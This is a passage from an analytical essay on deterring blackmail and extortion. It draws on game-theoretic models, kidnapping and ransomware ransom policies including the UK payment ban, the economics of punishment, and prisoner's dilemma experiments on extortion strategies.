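Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more the longer the series and the more the defender cares about the future. They also find that as the rivals' doubts shrink toward zero, a defender with a reputation almost never has to fight, though the fear of a fight can still deter entry. If the series never ends, the chain can deter entry without such doubts, because there is no last town from which to reason backward. Deterrence is then one of many equilibria.

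Both models assume that later challengers see every earlier response. Blackmail often happens in private, which works against the target because a refusal that nobody hears about builds no reputation. Paying in secret is also tempting, since it doesn't hurt the target's reputation unless the blackmailer tells others whom to try next. The blackmailer may have a reputation to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson also model a single challenger who returns repeatedly, with each side unsure of the other's payoffs. Both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give up first.

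### When refusal deters

Refusal deters blackmailers only if they know about the policy, can tell which targets follow it, and change their behavior when threats stop working.

Announcing the policy does not show that a defender will follow it. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that a state that would back down has the same reason to claim it will fight as one that would fight. They compare two remedies. A defender can visibly spend money before any challenge, as states do with military exercises, or it can arrange to suffer a penalty if it later backs down, like the blackmailer who posts a bond. It is difficult to make the penalty large enough. Researchers have found signs that leaders suffer for backing down, but weaker evidence that they typically suffer enough to make them follow through.

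Sawada and colleagues propose a less burdensome arrangement for a defender that doesn't yet know how much a future dispute will matter to it. Before finding out, the defender commits to a rule about which visible step it will take in each case, but remains free to fight or yield. An ordinary signal has to burden the sender enough that an irresolute defender wouldn't copy it. Here the rule prevents copying, so the least burdensome step that others can recognize is enough. If the defender is likely to be resolute, the best rule has it take the burdensome step when it turns out to be irresolute, so doing nothing signals resolve.

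A target can also accidentally make it unclear whether it gives in to threats. A doctor in Finland, commenting on *Blackmail, continued*, described relatives who threatened complaints and bad press unless he moved a fairly healthy patient straight into a nursing home. He hadn't given in, and had suffered only some harmless badmouthing. But in a couple of other cases, he had done what the blackmailer wanted because it was also the right medical decision. He worried about the signal this sent, with good reason, because an observer couldn't distinguish it from giving in.

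Whether a refuser can be identified depends on the blackmailer as well as the target. Suppose ten firm refusers live among a thousand people who pay. A committed blackmailer who threatens all of them earns 9,000 from the payers and loses 30 on the refusers. It could save the 30 by sparing the ten, if it could recognize them. But the payers might then conclude that refusing gets people spared, and if four of them began refusing and were spared too, the blackmailer would lose 36. As one commenter on the post observed, the blackmailer must also convince the payers that it can tell the two groups apart. If it can, the refusers are safe however few they are; otherwise, it does better to threaten everyone.

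The remaining requirement is that the blackmailer respond to incentives. Another commenter compared a typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everyone with many charges, convicts those who plead guilty on reasonable terms and seeks harsh sentences for the rest, regardless of any signals it receives. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works and their superiors reward them for it, so they would presumably stop if it no longer worked. Both commenters may be right on different timescales, since an institution can ignore ten refusers for years and still change course when most defendants refuse.

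Some blackmailers would not change course even then, perhaps because they enjoy carrying out threats or have bound themselves without looking at whom they face. Sawada and colleagues find that when some challengers are undeterrable, a penalty for backing down can make war more likely, because it locks defenders into fights they would otherwise have avoided by conceding. A target that binds itself to refuse runs the same risk. Suppose every blackmailer it meets would threaten it if it were known to pay, and a share *u* would threaten it and carry out the threat even if it were known to refuse. The target loses 10 per blackmailer if it always pays. If it binds itself to refuse, it loses an average of 50*u* per blackmailer, because the others stay away, so refusing is better only if *u* is below 20%. The critical risk therefore applies to the choice of a policy as well, with the share of undeterrable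 blackmailers replacing the chance that a blackmailer will carry out its threat.

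## What ransom policies show about refusal

How many blackmailers would ignore a policy of refusal has to be estimated from records of coercion, and the best of these concern kidnapping and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand money from the owner. A government that refuses to pay ransoms, or forbids others to pay them, may reduce the total number of attacks. It may also just divert attackers to other targets, and it may leave their victims worse off. A study that counts only one of these effects can make the same policy look like a success or a failure, depending on which effect it counts.

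The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists grew out of an answer at a press conference. In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September took two US diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to "blackmail demands". The captors heard the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Jenkins (2018), who began studying hostage-taking for the research organization RAND in 1972, recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* how this answer became a general rule. The original purpose was mainly to stop host governments from leaving Washington to deal with the kidnappers, not to deter kidnappings.

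### When a pledge should work

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to study when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In their model, which Sandler and Arce (2003) summarize in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that an abduction will fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect a net gain, given their chances of seizing a hostage and winning a concession.

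Extending the running example shows how protection and refusal work together. Suppose kidnappers value the publicity from holding a hostage at 4. Their payoff is then 13 if the government concedes, and 1 if it refuses and they carry out their threat. Suppose also that their payoff from a failed abduction is −5. If the chance of failure is *f*, kidnappers facing a government that always concedes expect 13(1 − *f*) − 5*f*, so they are deterred only if *f* is above 72%. Against a government that never concedes, they expect (1 − *f*) − 5*f*, so stopping slightly more than one attempt in six is enough to deter them. Without protection, they would expect a payoff of 1, so even certain refusal would not deter them.

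According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge not to negotiate works only under demanding conditions. Terrorists must believe the pledge, and they must gain nothing from an abduction unless they win a concession. Protection must be good enough to make abductions fail, and the government must know in advance how much it will lose by refusing. Sandler and Arce's later survey, *Terrorism* (2007), identifies at least five unstated assumptions behind a policy of never conceding and finds that they seldom hold in practice.

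Governments often don't know how much harm refusal will do because they don't know whom the terrorists will seize. A government may sincerely pledge to refuse, then find that the particular hostages matter more than the pledge. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration bartered arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Sandler and Arce suggest that, to keep its pledge, a government would need to give up its discretion, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding, the same device as Schelling's penalty for paying blackmail.

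### Countries that concede and countries that refuse

Sandler later tested the policy against data on political kidnappings worldwide from 1978 to 2013. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares the United States and the United Kingdom with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of the ten also belong to the EU, so those two groups overlap heavily. Jenkins gives the share of cases in each group that ended in concessions.

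| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These countries differ less in practice than in reputation. Even after 2001, kidnappers got something in about one in ten cases involving American hostages, possibly because other governments sometimes make concessions on their behalf. Kidnappers got nothing in three-quarters of the cases involving the ten countries reputed to pay.

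The statistical model treats the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an underlying rate. It estimates from the data when that rate jumped and how much the kidnappers' earlier successes in obtaining concessions raised it. For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues find that these successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. For the whole period from 1978, the range is 26% to 57%. They emphasize the later years because the United States and the United Kingdom kept to their pledges more closely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the British figure in the table hardly changes. In a University of Texas at Dallas press release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler describes the result as trading one hostage for another, since each release through a concession leads to roughly one more abduction.

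A country that refuses to pay can still have many citizens kidnapped. The same press release gives the United States 84 victims since 2001, more than any other country. Sandler claims there would have been many more if Washington had paid. If the estimated 87% increase for the American and British group applied to those 84, the number would have been about 157. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the finding depends on how well the model separates the effect of concessions from everything else that makes kidnappings more frequent. For example, a terrorist group that expands into a region where many Europeans work will take more European hostages and also win more concessions, even if no concession causes a later abduction.

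### Doubts about the American record

Jenkins finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnapping. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists or apparent terrorists between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The peak came about twenty years after Nixon's answer. But these totals can hardly settle whether the policy deters, because they average only about eight cases a year and kidnappings for cash in Latin America make up much of the peak. The database also lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German cases, so the United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, have the most cases. These counts are not adjusted for how many people of each nationality live or travel where kidnappers operate.

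Jenkins reviews two other studies with similar findings. Loertscher and Milton of West Point looked at jihadist kidnappings from 2001 to 2015 and found little sign that groups chose victims by nationality. They found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the media often criticize France for paying ransoms. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman of the think tank New America examined 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

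Jenkins and Brandt and colleagues disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Jenkins looks for a visible fall in kidnappings after a country adopts a policy of refusal, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more there would have been without one. Jenkins admits he is unsure, but he thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. His early cases include Brazil, which released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.

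Kidnappers often seize whoever they can reach, and in some countries criminal gangs sell their captives to terrorists. If kidnappers don't learn a victim's nationality until afterwards, a country's refusal to pay gives its own citizens no special protection. A concession by any country would still make every foreigner more valuable as a hostage, and a comparison between nationalities would miss that effect even if it were large. The comparison can also overstate the effect of concessions if citizens of the countries that pay are easier to kidnap. Jenkins notes that some of the al Qaeda kidnappers active after 2001 operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons.

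Many kidnappers also want something that the US government's refusal doesn't deny them, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or concessions from another government. Islamic State killed some hostages partly to increase the pressure on countries whose citizens it still held, much as an extorter with many targets makes an example of one who resists. Other kidnappers want only cash. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 American cases, and Jenkins believes that most of them were criminal gangs. The government's policy makes little difference to a gang that expects the hostage's family or employer to pay, which the government has generally allowed.

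Secret deals make ransom policies harder to study and weaken their effect. Governments that pay usually deny it, so researchers may misclassify a country or a case. Kidnappers also have trouble telling whether a ransom was paid. Some terrorists mistook rescues and escapes for disguised ransoms, and when the Syrian branch of al Qaeda freed an American journalist in 2014 after Qatar negotiated for him, people speculated about a payment although everyone involved denied one. Such suspicions are sometimes reasonable. In 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay held an American official, the US government considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information.

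### What happens to the hostages

The evidence that hostages fare worse if their countries refuse to pay ransoms is clearer than the evidence on deterrence. According to the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. They killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of the British hostages they held. New America found that jihadists freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three from the United Kingdom and one in four from the United States. It also found that more French hostages died after France began moving toward a policy of refusal in 2010.

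Jenkins cautions that the policy may explain only part of the gap, because jihadists were also intensely hostile to the United States and at war with it. The West Point researchers reply, in effect, that jihadists view France similarly but release far more of its citizens.

Whether refusal saves lives among potential hostages depends on how much of the gap the policy causes. Suppose terrorists would seize 100 of a country's citizens if it refused and 187 if it conceded, based on the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues.

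| Effect of conceding on the death rate | Deaths if the country refuses | Deaths if it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| falls from 47% to 12% | 47 | 22 |
| falls from 47% to 25% | 47 | 47 |
| stays at 47% | 47 | 88 |

Refusal therefore saves lives only if conceding would leave the death rate above about 25%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different sets of cases. It also leaves out the ordeal of the 87 additional captives and what terrorists do with the ransom money. The use of ransom money matters greatly to American officials, whose stated aim has shifted over the decades from deterring kidnappers to cutting off terrorist funds.

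### Kidnappers who change targets

When urban guerrillas began kidnapping people in Argentina around 1970, the government refused their demands. The guerrillas turned to corporations, which paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than a million dollars, an amount that guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay needed about thirty bank robberies to raise. The Argentine government's refusal may have protected its officials, but the guerrillas kept kidnapping until the military regime destroyed them in a campaign of repression that also targeted the rest of the opposition.

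Attackers can switch methods as well as victims. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists immediately shifted from hijacking planes to kidnapping after American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage taking* (2009) finds that kidnappings tend to rise when hijackings fall, and that past concessions contribute more to later kidnappings than any other factor in the study. Metal detectors are a form of protection, not refusal, but a fall in one kind of attack overstates the benefit of either if another kind replaces it.

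Sandler and Arce also describe a model in which two countries share a terrorist enemy that attacks wherever it expects to gain more. Each country has a reason to outspend the other on protection, because protection works partly by diverting attacks to the other country. A country that refuses ransoms while its neighbours pay may benefit in the same way. If kidnappers choose victims by nationality, its losses fall, but its neighbours' losses may rise, and the number of hostages worldwide may stay the same.

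### Arrests, asset freezes and bans

Paying ransoms does not always lead to frequent kidnapping. Families in the United States routinely pay kidnappers, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the culprits and courts punish them severely. Jenkins concludes that capturing kidnappers and destroying their organizations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* adds that embassy takeovers became rarer as embassies turned into virtual fortresses. Governments grew less willing to yield at about the same time, and many people credited their refusals for the decline. However, Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally failed to curb kidnappings, a result they attribute to the dominance of religious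 fundamentalists.

The same difficulty affects Italy's 1991 law, which froze the assets of kidnap victims' relatives so that they could not raise a ransom. Such a law commits families to refusing, and kidnappers can know about it. Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransoms for a time "with little apparent effect", and that abductions in Europe ended because the groups behind them were destroyed. A drop in recorded kidnappings after such a law would be hard to interpret, because the police may have caught more gangs, or families who wanted to pay may have stopped reporting abductions so that the state would not freeze their money. Jenkins warns that a ban can drive negotiations underground in this way and make criminals of the victims' relatives.

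### Ransomware and the British ban

Governments can also try refusal against ransomware attackers, who mostly want money. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the crime. In the older one, criminals spread the software indiscriminately and demand the same small ransom from every victim. In the targeted version, they may spend weeks inside one large organization's network, read its accounts to estimate what it can pay, and then haggle.

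In their model, an attacker who demands *R* and receives a counteroffer of *C* breaks off negotiations with probability 1 − (*C*/*R*)^*a*, where *a* measures the attacker's aggressiveness. Offering half the demand carries a 50% risk of losing the data when *a* is 1 and a 75% risk when *a* is 2. Walking away loses the attacker money but discourages later victims from making low offers. An organization banned from paying has to offer zero, so in the model it is certain to lose its data. The attacker also loses whatever it invested in the attack, so it has a reason to avoid such an organization if it learns of the ban in time.

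Victims seem to be paying less often even without bans. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites estimates from one firm, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, and the gangs' total income fell for the second year running, to around $820 million. Falling income doesn't show that attacks have become rarer. In the running example, a bluffer profits even when most targets refuse, as long as more than one in ten pays.

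North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay ransomware demands, but it is still unclear whether their bans have reduced attacks. The British government opened a consultation on a wider ban in January 2025 and confirmed in July that it would pursue one for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its case rested largely on expectations. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% believed it would deter attacks on the organizations it covered. In mid-2026, a Computer Weekly commentary, *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, suggested that the plan had lost momentum.

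The UK government revived its proposed ban on ransomware payments on December 3, 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban will go into the National Security Bill and cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet law, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce it. According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, organizations that pay could face fines or other sanctions, and the rules would also apply when criminals threaten only to publish stolen data. Other private firms could still pay, because the government considers a general ban disproportionate.

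Whether a ban on ransom payments would reduce attacks depends partly on how attackers choose their victims. In early 2025, the defence think tank RUSI held a workshop for 38 people, mostly senior figures from industry along with regulators and officials. Help Net Security reports that some participants doubted a ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't single out Britain, which probably accounts for a single-digit percentage of victims worldwide. If that share is 5% and 30% of victims everywhere pay, even a ban that stopped every British payment would lower the worldwide payment rate only to 28.5%, a change that indiscriminate attackers would barely notice. The ban would matter more to targeted attackers, who study an organization before making a demand and could learn that it is not allowed to pay.

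Those attackers could also turn to organizations outside the ban. An executive at the security vendor OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that this was likely, and that many public bodies already had policies against paying. His company may benefit from such warnings, but the Argentine guerrillas' move from officials to executives makes the prediction plausible. If he is right about existing policies, the ban would change less than its wording suggests. It could still make refusal more believable, but a hospital that would lose far more from weeks of disruption than from a fine may pay anyway and try to hide it.

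Hospitals that obey the ban could be worse off, because they may have to work without patient records while they rebuild their systems, and their patients would bear some of the risk. The £90 million that the government has promised alongside the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses. Eastern Eye quotes Jen Ellis, a consultant and member of the Ransomware Task Force, who thinks a ban could push organizations to get better at withstanding attacks but is "somewhat cynical" that it would stop the attacks. Better backups would reduce the harm from each refusal and make the organization a less promising target.

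The plan will also make its own results harder to measure. Medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, and many attacks may now go unreported. Recorded attacks on private firms would then rise even if the true number stayed the same, which could look as if gangs had shifted from the public sector to private firms. A fair evaluation would need comparable counts from before and after the reporting rule, and would have to track similar organizations in countries without a ban.

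## Deciding whether to punish, and how hard

If some targets refuse to pay, a blackmailer still keeps whatever the others pay. Punishment can make the blackmailer lose enough from each refusal to cancel out those payments, so it can deter a blackmailer who expects most people to give in. Suppose a target in the running example can retaliate after refusing, perhaps by exposing the blackmailer or going to court, and that retaliating lowers the target's payoff by 5 and the blackmailer's by 20.

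A committed blackmailer earns 9 from each payer and loses 3 on each refuser, or 23 if the refuser punishes. If a share *q* of targets pays and all the others punish, the blackmailer averages 9*q* − 23(1 − *q*) per target, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 23/32, or about 72%. For any average loss *L* per refuser, blackmail is profitable when *q* exceeds *L*/(9 + *L*). If half the refusers punish, *L* is 3 + 10 = 13. If they all try to punish but catch only one blackmailer in ten, *L* is 3 + 2 = 5. A bluffer loses 2 less per refuser in every case.

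| Refusers' response | Committed blackmailer's average loss per refuser | Share that must pay: committed blackmailer | Share that must pay: bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| All try, and catch one in ten | 5 | 36% | 25% |
| Half punish | 13 | 59% | 55% |
| All punish | 23 | 72% | 70% |

Punishment also makes it easier for a group of targets to protect itself. Without it, a committed blackmailer with 1,000 targets stops making a profit only when 750 of them would refuse. If refusers also punish, 282 are enough, and because the blackmailer then threatens nobody, none of them has to spend the 5 on punishing. But if there are too few refusers to deter the blackmailer, punishing adds to the targets' losses. With 250 refusers who punish, the blackmailer still makes 1,000, and the targets lose 21,250 in total instead of 20,000.

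Punishment by refusers can't deter a blackmailer who is certain that everyone will pay, however severe it is. If 95% of targets pay, each refuser would have to make the blackmailer lose 171 for blackmail to break even. If blackmailers can also be punished after they get their money, blackmail loses money even when every target pays, as long as the expected punishment for each threat exceeds 9. With a punishment of 20, this requires catching more than 45% of blackmailers. A target with too much at stake to refuse can therefore still help to deter blackmail by paying and then going to the police.

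### Probability and severity

These calculations multiply the severity of the punishment by the chance that the blackmailer suffers it. The economist Gary Becker built a general theory of law enforcement on the same idea in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. If the offence brings *Y*, and the offender has a probability *p* of receiving a punishment equivalent to losing *f*, its expected utility is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *U* measures how much the offender values each result. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, so a one in ten chance of losing 20 deters them as much as a one in a hundred chance of losing 200.

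That seems to favor rare but very harsh punishments. Catching more offenders requires spending on police, judges and juries, while the cost of longer sentences for those already caught is less obvious. Becker suggests that this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. In his model, if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, society loses least when the probability of punishment is almost zero and the punishment is enormous.

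Friedman (1981) contrasts two ways of setting the penalty. Richard Posner's rule divides the damage by the probability of punishment, while the alternative starts from the criminal's gain. If one blackmailer in ten is caught and the target's loss counts as the damage, Posner's rule sets a penalty of 100 for a successful demand for 10. Any penalty above 90 would take away the blackmailer's expected gain. The two numbers are close because blackmail mostly moves money from one person to another. They differ more if the blackmailer carries out the threat, which raises the damage to 50 and Posner's penalty to 500.

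People with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of conviction matters more than the sentence. Becker shows that this would follow if offenders like risk, because a small chance of a large loss then bothers them less than a larger chance of a smaller one. He cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich from American state data on seven felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those estimates are old and compare states that differ in many other ways, but they count against relying on severity alone. A blackmailer willing to gamble on an unknown target's response may well like risk.

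Blackmailers who make more threats are more likely to be convicted at least once. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of conviction for each offence. If *p* is one in ten, a blackmailer who makes ten threats has about a 65% chance of being convicted. Stigler notes that this gives criminals a strong reason to make few attempts for very large sums. Punishment might therefore reduce the number of threats but increase the size of the remaining demands.

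### Who pays for punishment

In the example, the target loses 50 by refusing a committed blackmailer, and retaliating costs it another 5, for a total loss of 55. Punishing saves the target money if it prevents, on average, more than a tenth of a future threat that would also have cost it 50. If the target would have paid the later demand, at a cost of 10, punishing has to prevent more than half a threat on average.

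Often the threat that punishment prevents would have gone to someone else. Suppose the punisher loses 5 by punishing, and this prevents, on average, one threat that would have made somebody lose 50. If a hundred people, including the punisher, were equally likely to receive that threat, the group saves 50, but the punisher's expected share is only 0.5. Each victim would therefore be better off leaving the punishment to another. With these numbers, punishing is worthwhile for the punisher only in a group of fewer than ten. Henrich and Boyd (2001) make the general point that people who punish provide a public good, and that those who cooperate but never punish can exploit them.

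Courts can solve this by making the punishment a payment. Becker points out that most punishments also hurt people other than the offender, since somebody has to build and staff the prisons, but a fine transfers money to someone else and wastes only the expense of collecting it. If a court made the blackmailer pay its 20 to the target, a target who spent 5 on the case would come out 15 ahead. A target who tried to collect the money privately by threatening exposure would also be committing blackmail.

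Another way is to share the work. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often gang up on free riders when it is worth the trouble, whereas earlier models had each punisher acting alone. In their model, members first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others are willing too. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes the model for general readers. Each punisher loses less as their number grows. In the group of a hundred, eleven people who split the 5 would each lose about 0.45 and gain 0.5. If exactly eleven have signed up, and the agreement lapses with any fewer, none of them gains by dropping out.

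Punishers also lose less when there are fewer offenders to punish. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses this to explain how people could have evolved to punish strangers in large groups. People who always cooperate give something up each time, while punishers lose little once offenders are rare. If only one target in a thousand receives a threat in a given year, a policy of punishing loses each target an average of 0.005. Free riders still do slightly better, but the difference is so small that other influences on behavior can easily outweigh it.

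### Punishing people who fail to punish

A group could instead penalize members who don't punish blackmailers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms, and studied it in a computer model in 1986. His simulated players differed in how readily they broke a norm and how readily they punished others for breaking it, and the strategies that scored higher spread. Punishing lowered the punisher's own score, so the willingness to punish tended to die out, and so did the norm. The norm held when players also punished anyone who had seen an offence and done nothing. A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results, but not his speculation that willingness to punish offenders has to be linked to willingness to punish people who fail to punish them.

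In a repeated game, one rule can enforce a metanorm at every level, covering the people who don't punish, the people who don't punish them, and so on. The rule requires members to punish anyone who broke it last time, including anyone who failed to punish when it required them to. A target who lets a blackmailer off saves 5, but loses 20 if the next member spends 5 to punish that target. The next member also has to choose between spending 5 and losing 20, and so does everyone after. As long as people expect to go on meeting and can see what the others did, nobody gains by being the first to stop punishing.

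The same reasoning applies to bad rules. A neighbourhood gang could require everyone to pay protection money, beat anyone who refuses or talks to the police, and treat anyone who helps a refuser as another refuser. If breaking the gang's rule means a loss of 20 and following it means a loss of 5, people will follow it, and the arrangement meant to suppress blackmail will support it instead. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the general point in their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

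*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that theorists have made too much of this result, which comes from the second of Boyd and Richerson's two models. In the first, punishers acted only against free riders, and there was already an equilibrium with substantial cooperation. The "anything else" appeared when they added punishment of cooperators who did not punish, which the paper calls a questionable assumption about real people. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people are choosy about what they punish. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tests whether people punish defection itself or any departure from what most others are doing. It finds that they punish defection, though a small proportion of punishment falls on people who cooperated. The warning therefore applies less to spontaneous anger at blackmailers than to organized schemes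 that punish bystanders for not punishing, since that feature is what lets a scheme enforce bad rules.

### Do people punish at their own expense?

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2002 experiment is the best-known evidence that people will punish at their own expense even when they don't benefit from it. Players in groups of four each received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, for a total of 1.6. A player who kept all 20 was 12 better off than if he had contributed them. In one condition, players could then see what the others had contributed and spend one unit to take three from any of them. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice, so any improvement in an offender's behavior would benefit other players but not the punisher.

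Most participants punished anyway, mostly targeting people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. A loss of 12 units cancels a free rider's gain, and the other three players could impose it by spending 4 units between them. *Punishment*, a survey of research on why humans and other animals punish, adds that people in laboratory games will pay to punish even when nobody else is watching. It suggests this may be a habit suited to ordinary life, where others may find out or the offender may return. If so, leaving punishment to others is a smaller problem among people than among agents who reason correctly about each encounter.

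A group of experiments on extortion comes closer to blackmail than a common project does. They use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. In the usual version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that one player can use a simple rule to fix the relation between the two scores, whatever the other player does.

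*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) gives the numbers for one such rule. The extortioner never cooperates after the other player has defected. It cooperates 69% of the time after both have cooperated, and 54% of the time after it defected against a cooperator. In the long run, its gain above 1 is three times the other player's. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73, which is more than either player would get from constant mutual cooperation, and the cooperator averages about 1.91. If the other player always defects, both get 1. The victim therefore does best by always cooperating and accepting the smaller share, but it can punish the extortioner by refusing. Complete refusal lowers the victim's average payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. The extortioner makes no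 explicit threat and leaves its victim better off than mutual defection would, so this is closer to insisting on an unfair share of a bargain than to the running example.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested rules of this kind on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without being told what the opponent was or how long the game would last. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than the student. In theory, every student should have cooperated throughout, and the extortionate programs should have earned the most.

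The extortioners earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing a generous program. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Each cent the student gave up therefore lost the program about 2.6 cents, a ratio that Hilbe and colleagues say is typical of experiments on punishment. In the running example, the assumed ratio is 4.

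Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment for unfairness, and more than half the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But students also tended to copy the opponent, cooperating 81.1% of the time after it had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. An extortioner defects often, so even someone unaware that it was taking an unfair share would cooperate with it little. They also considered whether the students just needed more time to learn, but doubted it because the generous rules were equally complicated and students learned to cooperate with those.

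Wang and colleagues followed this up with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer. The earlier result held when students didn't know, and it was stronger over 500 rounds. When students did know, the two kinds of program earned about the same over 60 rounds, but extortion earned more over 500, at 2.94 per round against 2.26. Students who knew cooperated with the extortioner more over time, from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. It seems that many people will resist exploitation by someone they take for a person but accept it from a machine once they have learned that resistance only costs them money. The experiment doesn't show whether they care less about unfairness from a machine or have stopped expecting the machine to change.

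When both players are people, the results depend on what else the extortioner stands to gain and whether the victim can hurt them. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports an experiment in which one player had more power than the others, including the power to replace them. Punishing is hard for a victim who expects to be replaced. Of the 29 powerful players, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the powerful players who did not, and their partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

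*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a 49-round game in which players could win a €10 bonus for doing better than their opponents. Victims again gave up money to punish extortioners, who earned less from the game itself than generous players did. But the bonus was larger than the loss from punishment, so extortion still paid, and the extortioners became no more cooperative toward the end. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to take more than an equal share but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just ended cooperation.

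### Limits on severity

Punishers sometimes punish the wrong person. If guilty people are punished with probability *p* and innocent people with probability *e*, staying innocent reduces the expected punishment by only (*p* − *e*)*f*, where *f* is the severity of the punishment. With *p* at one in ten, *e* at one in twenty and a punishment of 20, deterrence falls from 2 to 1. Stigler likewise says that convicting innocent people encourages crime. Doubling the severity to 40 would restore the deterrence, but it would also double the harm done by each mistake, including mistaking an honest offer for a threat. Harsh punishment also gives people a reason to cause mistakes. In the running example, the sender of a threat gives up 1, so someone who can fake a rival's signature could give up 1 to make the target inflict 20 on the rival.

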